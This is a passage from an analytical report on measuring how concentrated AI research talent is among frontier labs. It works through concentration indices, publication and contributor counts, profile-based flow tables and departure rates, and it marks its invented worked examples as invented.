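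A compromise is to weight outside jobs by how likely researchers are to take them. If a job at one of the 500 invented universities counts as a tenth of a lab job, the HHI is 0.244, compared with 0.295 when only lab jobs count and 0.074 when university jobs count in full. The weight of a tenth is also invented, and job histories could supply a better one.

Location narrows the market again. Suppose only two of the five labs have offices in a certain city, with 300 and 200 researchers there. For a researcher whose family cannot move from that city, the HHI is 0.52 and the effective number of employers is 1.9, regardless of the worldwide figures.

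None of these studies covered frontier researchers, and their results are too indirect to give an estimate for a lab. According to a literature review from CEPR, concentration in some settings has little correlation with direct measures of employers' power. Very high salaries don't rule out that power, because pay might be higher still if more labs were bidding. An HHI can't be used to test this without evidence on where researchers would go.

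### Weighting researchers by quality

The indices so far give every researcher equal weight. If a few people produce most of the advances, as the idea of talent density suggests, it makes sense to give them more. The formulas stay the same, but a lab's share becomes the total weight of its researchers divided by the total weight of everyone in the field.

Citations are the obvious weight, but they are so uneven that a few people can change which lab ranks first. Suppose that ten people, all at the smallest of the five labs, each have 1,000 times as many citations as each of the other 9,990 researchers. Weighting by citations raises that lab's share from 4% to 52%, the largest of the five, and raises the HHI from 0.295 to 0.344. If five of the ten then move to the lab with 4,000 researchers, that lab takes the lead with 45% and the small lab drops to 27%.

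A simple check is to calculate the effective number of individuals, using each person's share of the total weight in place of each employer's share of the staff. Here it is about 40, so the result is about as fragile as one based on 40 people, even though the dataset has 10,000 names. A single wrong affiliation among the top ten would shift 5% of the total weight.

Capping the weights makes the index more stable. If nobody can count for more than 50 ordinary researchers, the small lab's share before the departures is 8.5% and the HHI is 0.274. But the choice of cap is a judgement, and a cap of 500 would give a very different ranking. It is sensible to publish the unweighted result next to the weighted one and to state how much the result changes when the top few people are removed.

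Weighting researchers by their contributions to major models reflects frontier work more closely than weighting them by citations, particularly for engineers who publish little. But the labs with the best models will have the most people credited on major models, so talent measured this way will correlate with capability even if talent had no effect. An analyst testing whether concentration predicts which lab leads has to use weights fixed before the models in question came out.

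## Estimating concentration from papers and author lists

Research papers list their authors' names and affiliations, so they are a free source of the headcounts these indices need. The records go back decades and cover universities as well as companies. The main weakness of this source is that companies publish only some of their research, and frontier labs have strong commercial reasons to withhold it.

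### From papers to shares

The analyst first chooses venues, the conferences and journals whose papers will count. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the first report from the think tank's project to track AI researchers, used a single conference, NeurIPS, which many people in the industry consider the best. Stanford HAI's AI Index uses much broader data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. The index counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, only 24% of them from conferences. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to the news site KrASIA. A count based on NeurIPS therefore leaves out most of the field, while one based on OpenAlex includes a lot of work unrelated to frontier models.

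The next step is to collect the authors. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) analysed every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The Economist took a random sample of 600, which had almost 4,000 authors, and looked up where they had studied. A sample like this is less informative than its number of authors suggests, because co-authors often share an employer. If they always did, all 4,000 authors would reveal no more about employers than one author from each of the 600 papers.

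The next step is to work out which names refer to the same person, since several people can share a name and one person can publish under two versions of theirs. Counting namesakes as one person makes output look more concentrated than it is, and counting one person as two makes it look less concentrated. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) began with almost 900,000 distinct names from 89 computer science conferences. They used names and employers to match about 276,600 of them to career profiles collected by Revelio Labs, then kept roughly 150,000 people whose profiles gave a degree and a job, about one in six of the original names. People without an online profile are missing, and they may be spread differently across employers.

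A paper shows only where each author worked at the time, and publishing can itself prompt a move. Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors whose papers ICLR, another leading AI conference, had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest among students and postdoctoral researchers. Relying on old affiliations therefore tends to overcount researchers at universities and undercount those at companies.

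Some affiliations are missing. OpenAlex may fill the gap with an employer inferred from the author's recent papers, which is unreliable for someone who has joined a lab and stopped publishing. The analyst also has to decide how to count people who work in a company's foreign offices. According to MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, most of Europe's leading AI researchers outside universities work for American companies, for example at Google DeepMind in London. Researchers there count as American if they are classified by their employer's headquarters and as British if they are classified by where they work. MacroPolo used headquarters in some of its charts and location in others.

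The analyst then decides how to divide credit for joint work. Suppose a paper has four authors. Two work at a university, one at a lab, and one at both.

| Rule (invented example) | Lab's credit | University's credit | Lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credit for each institution on the paper | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One credit for each author at each institution | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| One credit for the paper, split equally among authors and then among each author's employers | 0.375 | 0.625 | 37.5% |

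The first two rules give full credit, so the credits for a single paper can add up to more than one. The third gives fractional credit. Praas and colleagues count each institution once per paper, the AI Index does the same with countries, and MacroPolo ranks institutions by fractional counts of authors. Full credit favours institutions that collaborate widely, because an institution with one author on a large team gets as much credit as an institution that produced a whole paper alone.

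None of these rules quite measures how many researchers an employer has, because someone with six papers is credited six times. To count researchers, it is better to count each person once per year and divide that count between employers only if the person has two.

### What NeurIPS shows about countries

MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022, using the country of each researcher's undergraduate degree as a stand-in for nationality. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that the 2019 sample was 675 authors. MacroPolo published the 2022 study as *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The Economist later applied the same method to 2025. The figure for American degrees in 2022 comes from a *New York Times* report that WRAL TechWire republished.

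| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | About 18% | 12% |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at an American institution | 59% | 42% | 32% |

In 2019 the United States led because it imported people. About 56% of the authors with Chinese first degrees were in the United States and only about a third were in China. By 2025 the share who had stayed in China was 68%. Researchers had also become less mobile in general. MacroPolo found that 42% worked outside their home country in 2022, a fall of 13 points in three years. (That implies 55% in 2019, although the first report gave 53%, so MacroPolo may have revised its data.)

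The American share of authors at NeurIPS fell from 59% in 2019 to 32% in 2025, while the number of accepted papers rose from 1,428 to 5,290. Applying those shares to the paper counts gives about 840 American papers in 2019 and 1,700 in 2025. The calculation is rough because the percentages refer to authors rather than papers, but it suggests that American output at the conference doubled even as its share fell, while Chinese output grew about twelvefold.

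China's lead in 2025 is also less certain than the trend behind it. The margin of error on the five-point gap would be about 2.6 points if the 4,000 authors in The Economist's sample were independent of one another, and about 6.6 points if co-authors always shared an employer. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, and near the high end the gap could be due to chance.

MacroPolo describes these authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers because the conference accepts about a fifth of submissions, but that rate applies to papers rather than people. An author who submits five papers, each with an independent 25% chance, has a 76% chance of getting at least one accepted. Authors who work on many teams will therefore qualify more easily than equally good researchers who write one paper a year. The author lists also include graduate students, whom few people would count as part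 of a country's workforce.

Sheehan, who worked on the first MacroPolo study, and Zhuang went back to the old sample and looked up the 100 researchers who in 2019 had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, and many of those had moved from universities since 2019. Following named people avoids one of the main faults of a yearly count, which is that it loses anyone who stops publishing.

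MacroPolo has closed, but a "version 3.0" of its tracker is now online. In December 2025, its web address still showed MacroPolo's farewell notice, which said that no new work would appear there. By June 2026 the address hosted MacroPolo Archive's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which has no named authors. The operators call the site an "independent research platform" in MacroPolo Archive's *Mapping AI's Global Landscape* but do not name an owner. Yet they credit a September 2026 article, MacroPolo Archive's *The EU's AI Watermark Mandate Is Here. Now What?*, to MacroPolo and the Paulson Institute. The data look wrong too. The figure for Chinese-educated researchers who were still in China in 2019 is less than half of MacroPolo's, and two pages of the site give different numbers for how many top researchers studied in China. Because the operator is unidentified, these figures can't be relied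 on as an update to MacroPolo's.

### What the wider publication record shows

The AI Index covers far more papers than NeurIPS and shows China further ahead. In 2024 China accounted for 17.8% of AI publications, Europe for 11.1%, India for 7.6% and the United States for 7.3%. The country was unknown for another 39.3%, a share that jumped that year, probably because the catalogue's coverage changed. Excluding the unknowns raises China's share to 29% and the American share to 12%, but this is fair only if the unknown papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest. With so many unknowns, a change from one year to the next may reflect the catalogue's coverage more than the research itself.

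The Index also sorts publications by sector. Among those with a known affiliation, universities produced 68.1% and companies 11.5%. Yet companies produced 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025, on a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. These counts partly depend on how the Index assigns credit, because it puts papers that companies wrote jointly with universities in a separate category. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, one more than the Index counts for all companies.

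OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other organisation, and Anthropic released seven. But neither appears among the 15 organisations that the Index charts as leading contributors to the most-cited papers of 2021 to 2024. An analyst who measured concentration from those papers would find Stanford and Google tied for first in 2024 and would miss two of the main employers of frontier researchers.

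### Linking papers to payroll records

One remedy is to use papers to find researchers and another record to follow them. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) did this for 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. They used Microsoft Academic Graph, a large publication database, and counted people as AI researchers if they had published most often in AI or a neighbouring field such as computer vision or data science.

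Names alone were not enough to find the same people in confidential Census Bureau data, since 16% of authors in the database had only a single letter for a first or last name. Akcigit and colleagues searched for people with a matching name within 50 miles of the workplace listed on the paper. They separately matched that workplace to the government's register of businesses. They then looked for a job that connected one of the candidates to that employer within two years of the paper's publication. This procedure matched 63% of paper-author pairs. Payroll records then showed where each matched person worked and what they earned, even if they never published again.

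The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Pay rose most at the top. The threshold for the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while the academic threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000. These figures exclude unexercised stock options and capital gains, so the actual gap was probably wider.

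The true proportion of active AI researchers in companies may have been below 68%, for three reasons. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals. People count as researchers from their first paper onwards, so someone who published once as a student and then took an ordinary programming job is still in the data. Some doctoral students are missing because their stipends do not appear in payroll records, which lowers the university share.

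The study also can't show how concentrated researchers are among frontier labs, because it gives no shares for individual companies. It shows that after 2017 young academics increasingly left for "incumbents", which it defines as firms with at least 1,000 employees that are at least 20 years old. But the data end in 2021, so companies founded after 2001, such as OpenAI and Meta, could not count as incumbents.

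Akcigit and colleagues measured how moving to industry affects publishing by comparing academics who did so with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, which makes this a better comparison than one with people who stayed put. Three years later, those in industry were publishing 65% fewer papers a year than they otherwise would have. (The estimate is −1.04 on a logarithmic scale, and e<sup>−1.04</sup> is 0.35.) Their chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points, or about a third. They also obtained more than six times as many patents.

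### How far paper counts understate company talent

A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers shows how this affects a count. Companies employ 680 of them and universities employ 320. Academics average two papers a year, and company researchers average 65% fewer, or 0.7. Every paper has one author, to keep the arithmetic simple. In a given year, 90% of the academics and 60% of the company researchers publish something.

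| What the analyst counts (all figures invented) | Companies | Universities | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 680 | 320 | 68% |
| People with at least one paper | 408 | 288 | 59% |
| Papers | 476 | 640 | 43% |

Companies employ more than two-thirds of the researchers but produce fewer than half of the papers. Counting distinct people instead of papers removes more than half of the error, because a researcher who drops from three papers to one still counts as one person.

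With s as companies' true share of researchers, p as their share of papers, and r as the papers written by a company researcher for each one by an academic, the correction is:

s = p / (p + r(1 − p))

With p at 43% and r at 0.35, this gives the correct answer of 68%, but the right r is hard to find. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined one of the six large technology companies with others who took tenure-track university posts. After five years, the company researchers published 57% fewer papers overall, but only 46% fewer at AI conferences. Using the 46% figure makes r 0.54 and gives companies 58% of the researchers instead of 68%. Miserocchi and colleagues also warn that people may publish unusually heavily just before they move, to attract an offer, which would exaggerate the drop.

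By contrast, Akcigit and colleagues' shares of people and papers imply an r of about 0.40 in 2001 and 0.22 at the end of the period, if each paper belongs to one sector. The later figure is lower than 0.35, presumably because many people in their industry group no longer do research at all. In the invented field, an r of 0.22 would put companies' share of people at 77%. Companies with 43% of the papers could therefore have anywhere from 58% to 77% of the people.

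Using one r for all companies creates another problem, because labs differ in how much they publish. Suppose two labs have 500 researchers each, and one publishes 350 papers a year while the other publishes 50 (again, invented numbers). The first has 87.5% of the papers, which gives an HHI of 0.78 when the correct value is 0.5. Paper counts can thus make companies as a group look smaller than they are and make the research inside them look more concentrated than it is.

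### When a lab changes its rules

Labs also change how much they publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. DeepMind had long been one of the more open labs, so a change there could affect any ranking based on papers.

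A publication delay lowers a lab's paper count temporarily, while a ban on some papers lowers it for as long as the ban lasts. If a hypothetical lab finishes 100 papers a year at a steady pace and in January starts holding each one for six months, only 50 will appear that year and 100 in each later year. An analyst who estimates staff numbers from paper counts would conclude that half the researchers had left and then come back. If vetting also blocks 40% of papers for good, 30 will appear in the first year and 60 in each later year, so some of the apparent loss of staff will be permanent.

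The estimates of r do not account for this. Akcigit and colleagues' estimate uses moves between 2004 and 2018, when companies such as Google were publishing freely to attract academics. The right value for a frontier lab in 2026 is probably lower, but no study has measured it. An analyst who sees a sudden drop in a lab's papers should therefore check other records before counting it as departures.

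Secrecy may also affect comparisons between countries. The Economist cautions that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, while Chinese companies favour open models and Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion. All three factors would raise China's share of NeurIPS authors relative to its share of researchers.

### Contributor lists in model reports

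Some labs publish a list of contributors with a new model. These lists can include engineers who never write papers, but each lab decides whom to name.

The Economist examined the 483 contributors listed for OpenAI's GPT-5, who included marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers. Of these, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, whereas about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. OpenAI may employ a smaller share of Chinese-educated researchers than other American institutions, but the mixture of jobs could account for much of the gap. If half the contributors were not researchers and none of that half had studied in China, the share among the researchers would be 30%.

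Lists also tend to grow, because labs lose nothing by adding a name and can cause resentment by leaving one out. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, also from 2025, lists more than 3,000 people, but that doesn't show that Google had six times as many frontier researchers as OpenAI that year. The more useful lists divide people by role. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance staff separately, and marks those who have left. Outsiders have used these details to trace the careers of DeepSeek's researchers.

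Anonymous reports are harder to correct for than inflated author lists. Rivals can use a contributor list to decide whom to recruit, so a lab that fears losing people has a reason to publish its report under the company's name alone. The lab then has no contributors in the data, however many it employs. Treating a missing list as zero would be a serious error, so the lab's count has to stay marked as missing until another source supplies it.

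Where contributor lists exist, an analyst can keep only the people in technical roles, count each person once across a year's reports, and compare the names with conference authors to see what share of each lab's technical staff publishes. Suppose lab E credits 400 technical contributors, of whom 80 published at a major conference that year, and lab F credits 200, of whom 120 published. F has 60% of the two labs' researchers if the analyst counts only conference authors, but E has 67% if the analyst counts everyone on the lists, because only one in five of E's contributors published, compared with three in five of F's. If E publishes no list the following year, the analyst can roughly estimate its technical staff by multiplying its number of conference authors by five, provided that its publication rules have not changed.

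## Tracking who moves between employers

Author lists show where people work, but rarely where they worked before or went next. Profiles on LinkedIn and similar sites help fill that gap because users list their past jobs with dates. An analyst can use millions of these profiles to build a flow table, which counts the people who moved between each pair of employers in a given period.

### From profiles to a flow table

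In this invented example, lab A starts the year with 4,000 staff and lab B with 1,000.

| Moved from (all figures invented) | To lab A | To lab B | To other employers | Total departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | – | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Lab B | 10 | – | 40 | 50 |
| Other employers | 990 | 670 | – | – |
| Total arrivals | 1,000 | 750 | – | – |

After adding arrivals and subtracting departures, A has 4,600 people at the end of the year and B has 1,700. If an independent headcount differs from these totals, the table has missed some moves or counted some twice. Revelio Labs does the same calculation monthly in its company data and removes people from the count the month after they leave.

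Most of the work in tracking moves is cleaning the profile data. According to Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), the company first removes fake accounts, which it detects from signs such as numbers in a name or missing dates, and merges profiles that belong to the same person. It then matches the different versions of each employer's name to a single company and sorts job titles into occupations. An analyst can then put each person's jobs in order and record a move wherever two consecutive jobs have different employers.

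The number of moves recorded depends on what counts as a different employer. Revelio Labs treats subsidiaries as part of their parent company by default, according to its *Methodologies*. A researcher who goes from Google DeepMind to another part of Google is then not counted as moving, and DeepMind's departures are combined with those of Google's sales staff unless the analyst asks for separate figures.

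Moves also differ in type. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes Noam Shazeer's and John Jumper's departures from Google in June as genuine lab-to-lab defections. It attributes Nvidia's acqui-hire of the team behind the start-up Essential AI to consolidation among start-ups, and lists Barret Zoph's second departure from OpenAI as unexplained. A basic flow table counts each person in the same way, but hiring a team of 30 in one deal is closer to one decision than to 30. It therefore helps to record the type of each move and calculate the totals with and without acqui-hires.

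### Late, vague and missing profiles

People can be slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, especially after a layoff. Data companies also revisit each profile only occasionally. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 58 days between visits in Revelio Labs' data. If 20 of the 80 people who moved from A to B had not yet updated their profiles, the raw table would show 60 moves. A's headcount would be 20 too high and B's 20 too low.

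Contracts can cause longer delays. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they drew their normal salaries but could not join a rival. Someone who resigned in January might not appear at the new lab until the following January.

Revelio Labs corrects for late updates by comparing old snapshots of each company's workforce with later ones. This shows how many moves usually come to light afterwards, and Revelio adds the expected number to its recent figures. It can also adjust for known events such as layoffs. The correction is likely to work less well when people most want the numbers, during a sudden, unannounced wave of departures.

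Vague titles are a particular problem at frontier labs, where "Member of Technical Staff" covers many jobs. Revelio Labs infers a person's occupation from their skills, job description, earlier titles and professional contacts. This can distinguish a technical manager from other managers, but because it relies partly on earlier jobs, it could also classify a former researcher who now sells software as a researcher.

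Users also rewrite the entries for their old jobs. Bloom and colleagues followed 29 million American profiles and found that about one in five users had changed a job's title or description at least 60 days after leaving it. In technology and information, the share was nearly one in three. Many of the recent edits added AI terms, so counting 2022's AI jobs from 2026 profiles overstates their number by about 30% and understates the growth since then. People also make more of these edits in the months before they change employers, which could make movers look more like AI workers than the colleagues who stayed.

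Some people have no profile, so Revelio Labs gives more weight to the types of worker its data tend to miss. If a nurse in Germany has a 25% chance of having a profile, each German nurse in the data counts as four people. This improves the totals but makes small flows erratic, because one nurse who changes hospitals counts as four moves. Revelio's public statistics also exclude employers with fewer than five visible profiles, so three researchers who left a lab to found a company would drop out of those statistics until their company had five.

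Coverage of China is especially weak. Revelio Labs has detailed occupational figures only for the United States. For other countries, it multiplies the chance that someone in a given occupation has a profile by the chance for that country, as if the two were independent. In a made-up example, those chances are 90% and 30%, which gives 27%, so each visible researcher counts as 3.7 people. If only 10% of the country's AI researchers actually have profiles, each should count as ten, and the estimate misses nearly two-thirds of them. Zeki's 2025 dataset of about 800,000 AI workers in 115 countries left out China, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*. A lack of recorded moves to Chinese labs is therefore poor evidence that few people went.

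### Hiring by listed companies, 2010 to 2022

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, uses about 535 million job records from Revelio Labs' profiles. It includes only moves between publicly listed companies headquartered in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia). A job counts as AI-related if its title or description contains at least one of 213 terms, and a move counts as an AI move if the job the person *left* was AI-related. The AI data therefore include a machine-learning engineer who became a bank manager but exclude an ordinary programmer hired by another company to train models.

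AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. Among companies that hired at least one AI worker in a given year, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.602 to 0.785, and the top tenth's share of hires rose from 55.8% to 73.0%. Hiring from other jobs was even more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient that stayed near 0.885 and a top-tenth share near 83%.

Part of the rise may only reflect the growing number of AI moves. Companies with AI staff gained an average of 1.65 AI workers a year, compared with 156 other workers, and the Gini can understate concentration when the numbers are that small. Suppose one company takes half of all hires and nine others share the rest equally. In a year with 18 hires, the Gini is 0.4. In a year with two hires, only two companies appear in the data, with one hire each, and the Gini is 0, even though the companies are just as attractive as before.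 Something similar happened in Southeast Asia in 2010, when only eight companies hired anyone from an AI job and all eight hired the same number. The effect could also explain some of the gap between AI hiring and other hiring.

Li and colleagues also tested for preferential attachment, the tendency of companies that have already hired many people to attract still more. They assumed that a company gains new hires at a rate proportional to k<sup>α</sup>, where k is the number it has hired since 2010. If α is 1, a company with ten times as many past hires gains ten times as many new ones, so on average each company's share of all hires stays the same. If α is above 1, the companies with the most past hires gain a growing share.

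| Market | α for AI moves | New hires with ten times the past hires | α for other moves | New hires with ten times the past hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.046 | 11.1 times as many | 0.965 | 9.2 times as many |
| Europe | 1.035 | 10.8 times as many | 0.960 | 9.1 times as many |
| Southeast Asia | 1.239 | 17.3 times as many | 0.972 | 9.4 times as many |

The leaders' extra advantage in AI is statistically clear in all three markets, but small in the United States and Europe. It also doesn't show that past hiring causes future hiring, because a company that pays better will attract more people every year, and the estimates don't separate these two explanations.

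Leading companies lost their positions more often in AI than in other jobs. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which gives a company a high score when it hires from other high-scoring companies, and called the top tenth the core. In an average year, 72.6% of the core American companies kept their place in the AI network, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs. The figures were 66.9% and 91.0% in Europe, and 32.0% and 79.8% in Southeast Asia.

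Some of this turnover is probably noise, because there are so few AI moves per company that one or two hires can lift a small company into the core for a single year. The core is also large, with about 225 of the 2,255 companies in the American AI network in 2022. The companies near the bottom of the core can change often even if those at the top stay the same. In 2022, the top companies were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

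A central position also went with a higher company value. When the logarithm of a company's PageRank rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (its shares plus its debt, minus its cash) was 2.3% higher the following year. This estimate compares each company with itself over time and controls for its assets, cash and numbers of AI and other workers; without those controls, it was 5.9%. Once the model included the other factors, a larger AI workforce went with a slightly lower company value.

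Li and colleagues then found that companies that had jumped sharply up the rankings were worth about 10% more in the following years than similar companies that had not. This is better evidence than the yearly comparison, but it doesn't show whether the higher ranking caused the higher value. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a company whose prospects improve may attract investors and recruits at the same time. The link with earnings was weaker than the link with value.

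The study is a poor guide to frontier researchers in particular. Its AI terms include "virtual reality", "semiconductor" and "fraud detection", and its ten most central US companies include JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. But a "Member of Technical Staff" who left the job description blank would match none of the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic are absent because they were not listed companies, so a researcher who left Google for either disappears from the table. The series stops in 2022 because the records of later moves are less complete.

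Other broad definitions have the same weakness. *AI Spillover is Different* used a similar keyword method and identified about 1.2 million AI workers in American employment records, more than 50 times as many as Zeki counted at its ten companies. LinkedIn's skill labels don't solve the problem either. Users report their own skills, and the "AI literacy" group includes ChatGPT and prompt engineering, according to the OECD's page *LinkedIn data*.

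### Dividing moves by staff

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, compared moves between some of the frontier labs in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11:1 in Anthropic's favour. "More likely" suggests that these figures are adjusted for the size of each lab, but SignalFire does not state whether they are.

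The difference matters. In the invented flow table, 80 people left A for B and ten left B for A, which gives a raw ratio of 8:1. But A had four times as many people who could leave. Its staff moved to B at a rate of 80 in 4,000, or 2%, and B's staff moved to A at a rate of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The corrected ratio is 2:1:

corrected ratio = raw ratio × (staff at B / staff at A) = 8 × (1,000 / 4,000) = 2

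Even a 2:1 ratio of moves from A to B to moves from B to A doesn't show that B especially attracts A's staff. A fifth of the people who left each employer went to the other. The whole difference comes from A losing 10% of its staff a year while B loses 5%, and the reasons people leave A may have nothing to do with B.

If SignalFire's ratios are raw counts and DeepMind had five times as many staff as Anthropic (an invented figure), adjusting for staff size would shrink the 11:1 ratio to about 2:1. The direction would reverse only if DeepMind had more than eleven times Anthropic's staff, or OpenAI more than eight times. Anthropic was still small in 2023, when SignalFire's period began, so a gap that large with DeepMind is less far-fetched than it would be today. SignalFire also gives no counts. The 8:1 ratio could come from eight moves one way and one the other, and a single extra return would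 then cut it to 4:1.

Its retention figures are easier to interpret because they are already shares. Two years after joining, 80% of recruits were still at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, the yearly loss is one minus the square root of the two-year figure, or about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. Nolan's 2025 article described these figures as retention among employees hired over the last two years, but that group would include people who had joined the week before and had barely had time to leave.

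These figures cover all employees, including recruiters and salespeople. Only people who joined by the end of 2022 could complete two years by the end of 2024, so the result for Anthropic is based on people who joined within about two years of its founding. The figure for Meta covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list Meta AI separately. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) left Meta AI out for the same reason and contains no new ratios for moves between labs.

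### Allowing for growth

Zeki's more recent data, which Nolan reported in August 2026, focus on research and advanced engineering roles. At DeepMind, the ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12:1 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2:1 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 22:1 at Anthropic, 5.7:1 at OpenAI and 3:1 at Meta, which hired heavily that year.

A lab can have a high ratio of arrivals to departures because few people leave or because it is hiring very quickly, so the ratios don't show that DeepMind's staff are eleven times as likely to leave as Anthropic's. In the invented flow table, B has 15 arrivals for each departure and A has 2.5. B's ratio is six times A's, but A's departure rate is only twice B's.

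If the lab's growth rate is known, simple algebra removes this effect. Growth equals arrivals minus departures, each as a share of the staff at the start. Arrivals equal the ratio times departures, so growth equals (ratio − 1) × the departure rate. Rearranged:

departure rate = growth / (ratio − 1)

For lab A, growth of 15% and a ratio of 2.5 give 15 / 1.5 = 10%. For lab B, the result is 70 / 14 = 5%. Both match the table. Applied to Zeki's figures, the formula gives:

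| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Staff growth a year | Implied departure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |

By this estimate, DeepMind's researchers leave at nearly four times the rate of Anthropic's, and OpenAI's rate is much closer to DeepMind's than the ratios suggest.

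These estimates are rough, mainly because the periods differ. The growth rates appear to be averages since 2022, but the ratios come from a single quarter or from 2025. If DeepMind's growth had slowed to 10% a year by the third quarter of 2026, its departure rate would be 10%. Rounding also affects DeepMind's estimate, because its ratio is close to 1. A ratio of 1.8 would give a departure rate of 34%, and 2.2 would give 23%. Rounding hardly affects Anthropic's estimate, but late updates could. If half of its departures had not yet appeared in the data, its true rate would be about 14%.

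The ratio can also fall without more people leaving. If a lab loses 100 people in each of two quarters but cuts its hiring from 1,200 to 200, its ratio drops from 12:1 to 2:1.

Sources may calculate departure rates with different denominators. Revelio Labs divides a year's departures by the average headcount over that year rather than the headcount at the start, which lowers the rate for any growing employer. Assuming steady growth, the same estimates would become 24% for DeepMind, 14% for OpenAI and 4% for Anthropic.

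The estimate for DeepMind is more than double the 12% implied by SignalFire's retention figures. DeepMind may have started losing people faster after 2024, researchers may leave more often than other staff, or the average growth rate may be too high for 2026. Following a fixed group of people removes the need for a growth rate. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 researchers credited on DeepMind's 2021 AlphaFold2 paper have since left, which is equivalent to losing about 11% of the remaining group each year for five years. These researchers are hardly typical, though, since they probably receive more job offers than their colleagues.

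Growth also changes what another of Zeki's findings means. Nolan reports a net loss of expertise in language and multimodal models at DeepMind, because these fields accounted for 19.2% of the people who left over twelve months but only 15.6% of those who joined. With two arrivals for every departure, though, 100 departures would remove 19 of these specialists and 200 arrivals would bring in 31. DeepMind would have lost specialists overall only if fewer than about 1.2 people joined for each person who left that year.

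Zeki found that DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest fall for any major lab in any region. As with the American share of NeurIPS authors, the number of DeepMind hires may have risen even though the share fell. For example, using invented totals, 490 hires out of 1,000 in the first period and 558 out of 3,000 in the second would give the same percentages.

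Zeki also found that 25% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These percentages are part of one row of a flow table. Calculating the net flow between DeepMind and Anthropic would also require the number of people who went from Anthropic to DeepMind.

### Lists of moves in the news

News reports name the people who move and sometimes explain why they moved, which profiles rarely do. But lists built from these reports are inconsistent. Keenable, an automated research tool, has produced several lists of researchers who moved between frontier labs from January 2025 onwards. Two of them end on 27 August 2026, but *The talent war runs one way* contains 14 moves and *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* contains 50.

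Lists of researcher moves disagree even on which lab is the largest source. Keenable's *Google DeepMind is the biggest donor in the frontier talent shuffle* runs to 2 September and lists 36 moves, 18 of them from DeepMind. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* ends one day later and lists 31 moves, more than half of them from OpenAI. The lists differ in which labs and jobs they include and how they treat duplicates. For another list, Keenable started with 55 rows from press reports and kept 21. None of these lists is reliable enough to use as a table of flows between employers.

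Two independently compiled lists can help estimate how many moves the press reported in total. Suppose one list has 40 moves, another has 30, and 20 appear on both. The first list includes two-thirds of the moves on the second. If it also includes two-thirds of all reported moves, the total is about 60. The true number of reported moves is probably higher, because both lists are likely to include the most famous people and miss the same obscure ones. The estimate also excludes moves that the press never reported, which are the majority.

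Press reports are more useful for checking a flow table than for building one. An analyst can look up each confirmed move in the profile data and record whether it appears and how late. If 35 of 50 confirmed moves appear within six months (again, invented numbers), the profile data are missing about 30% of moves six months after they happen, at least among researchers well known enough to make the news.

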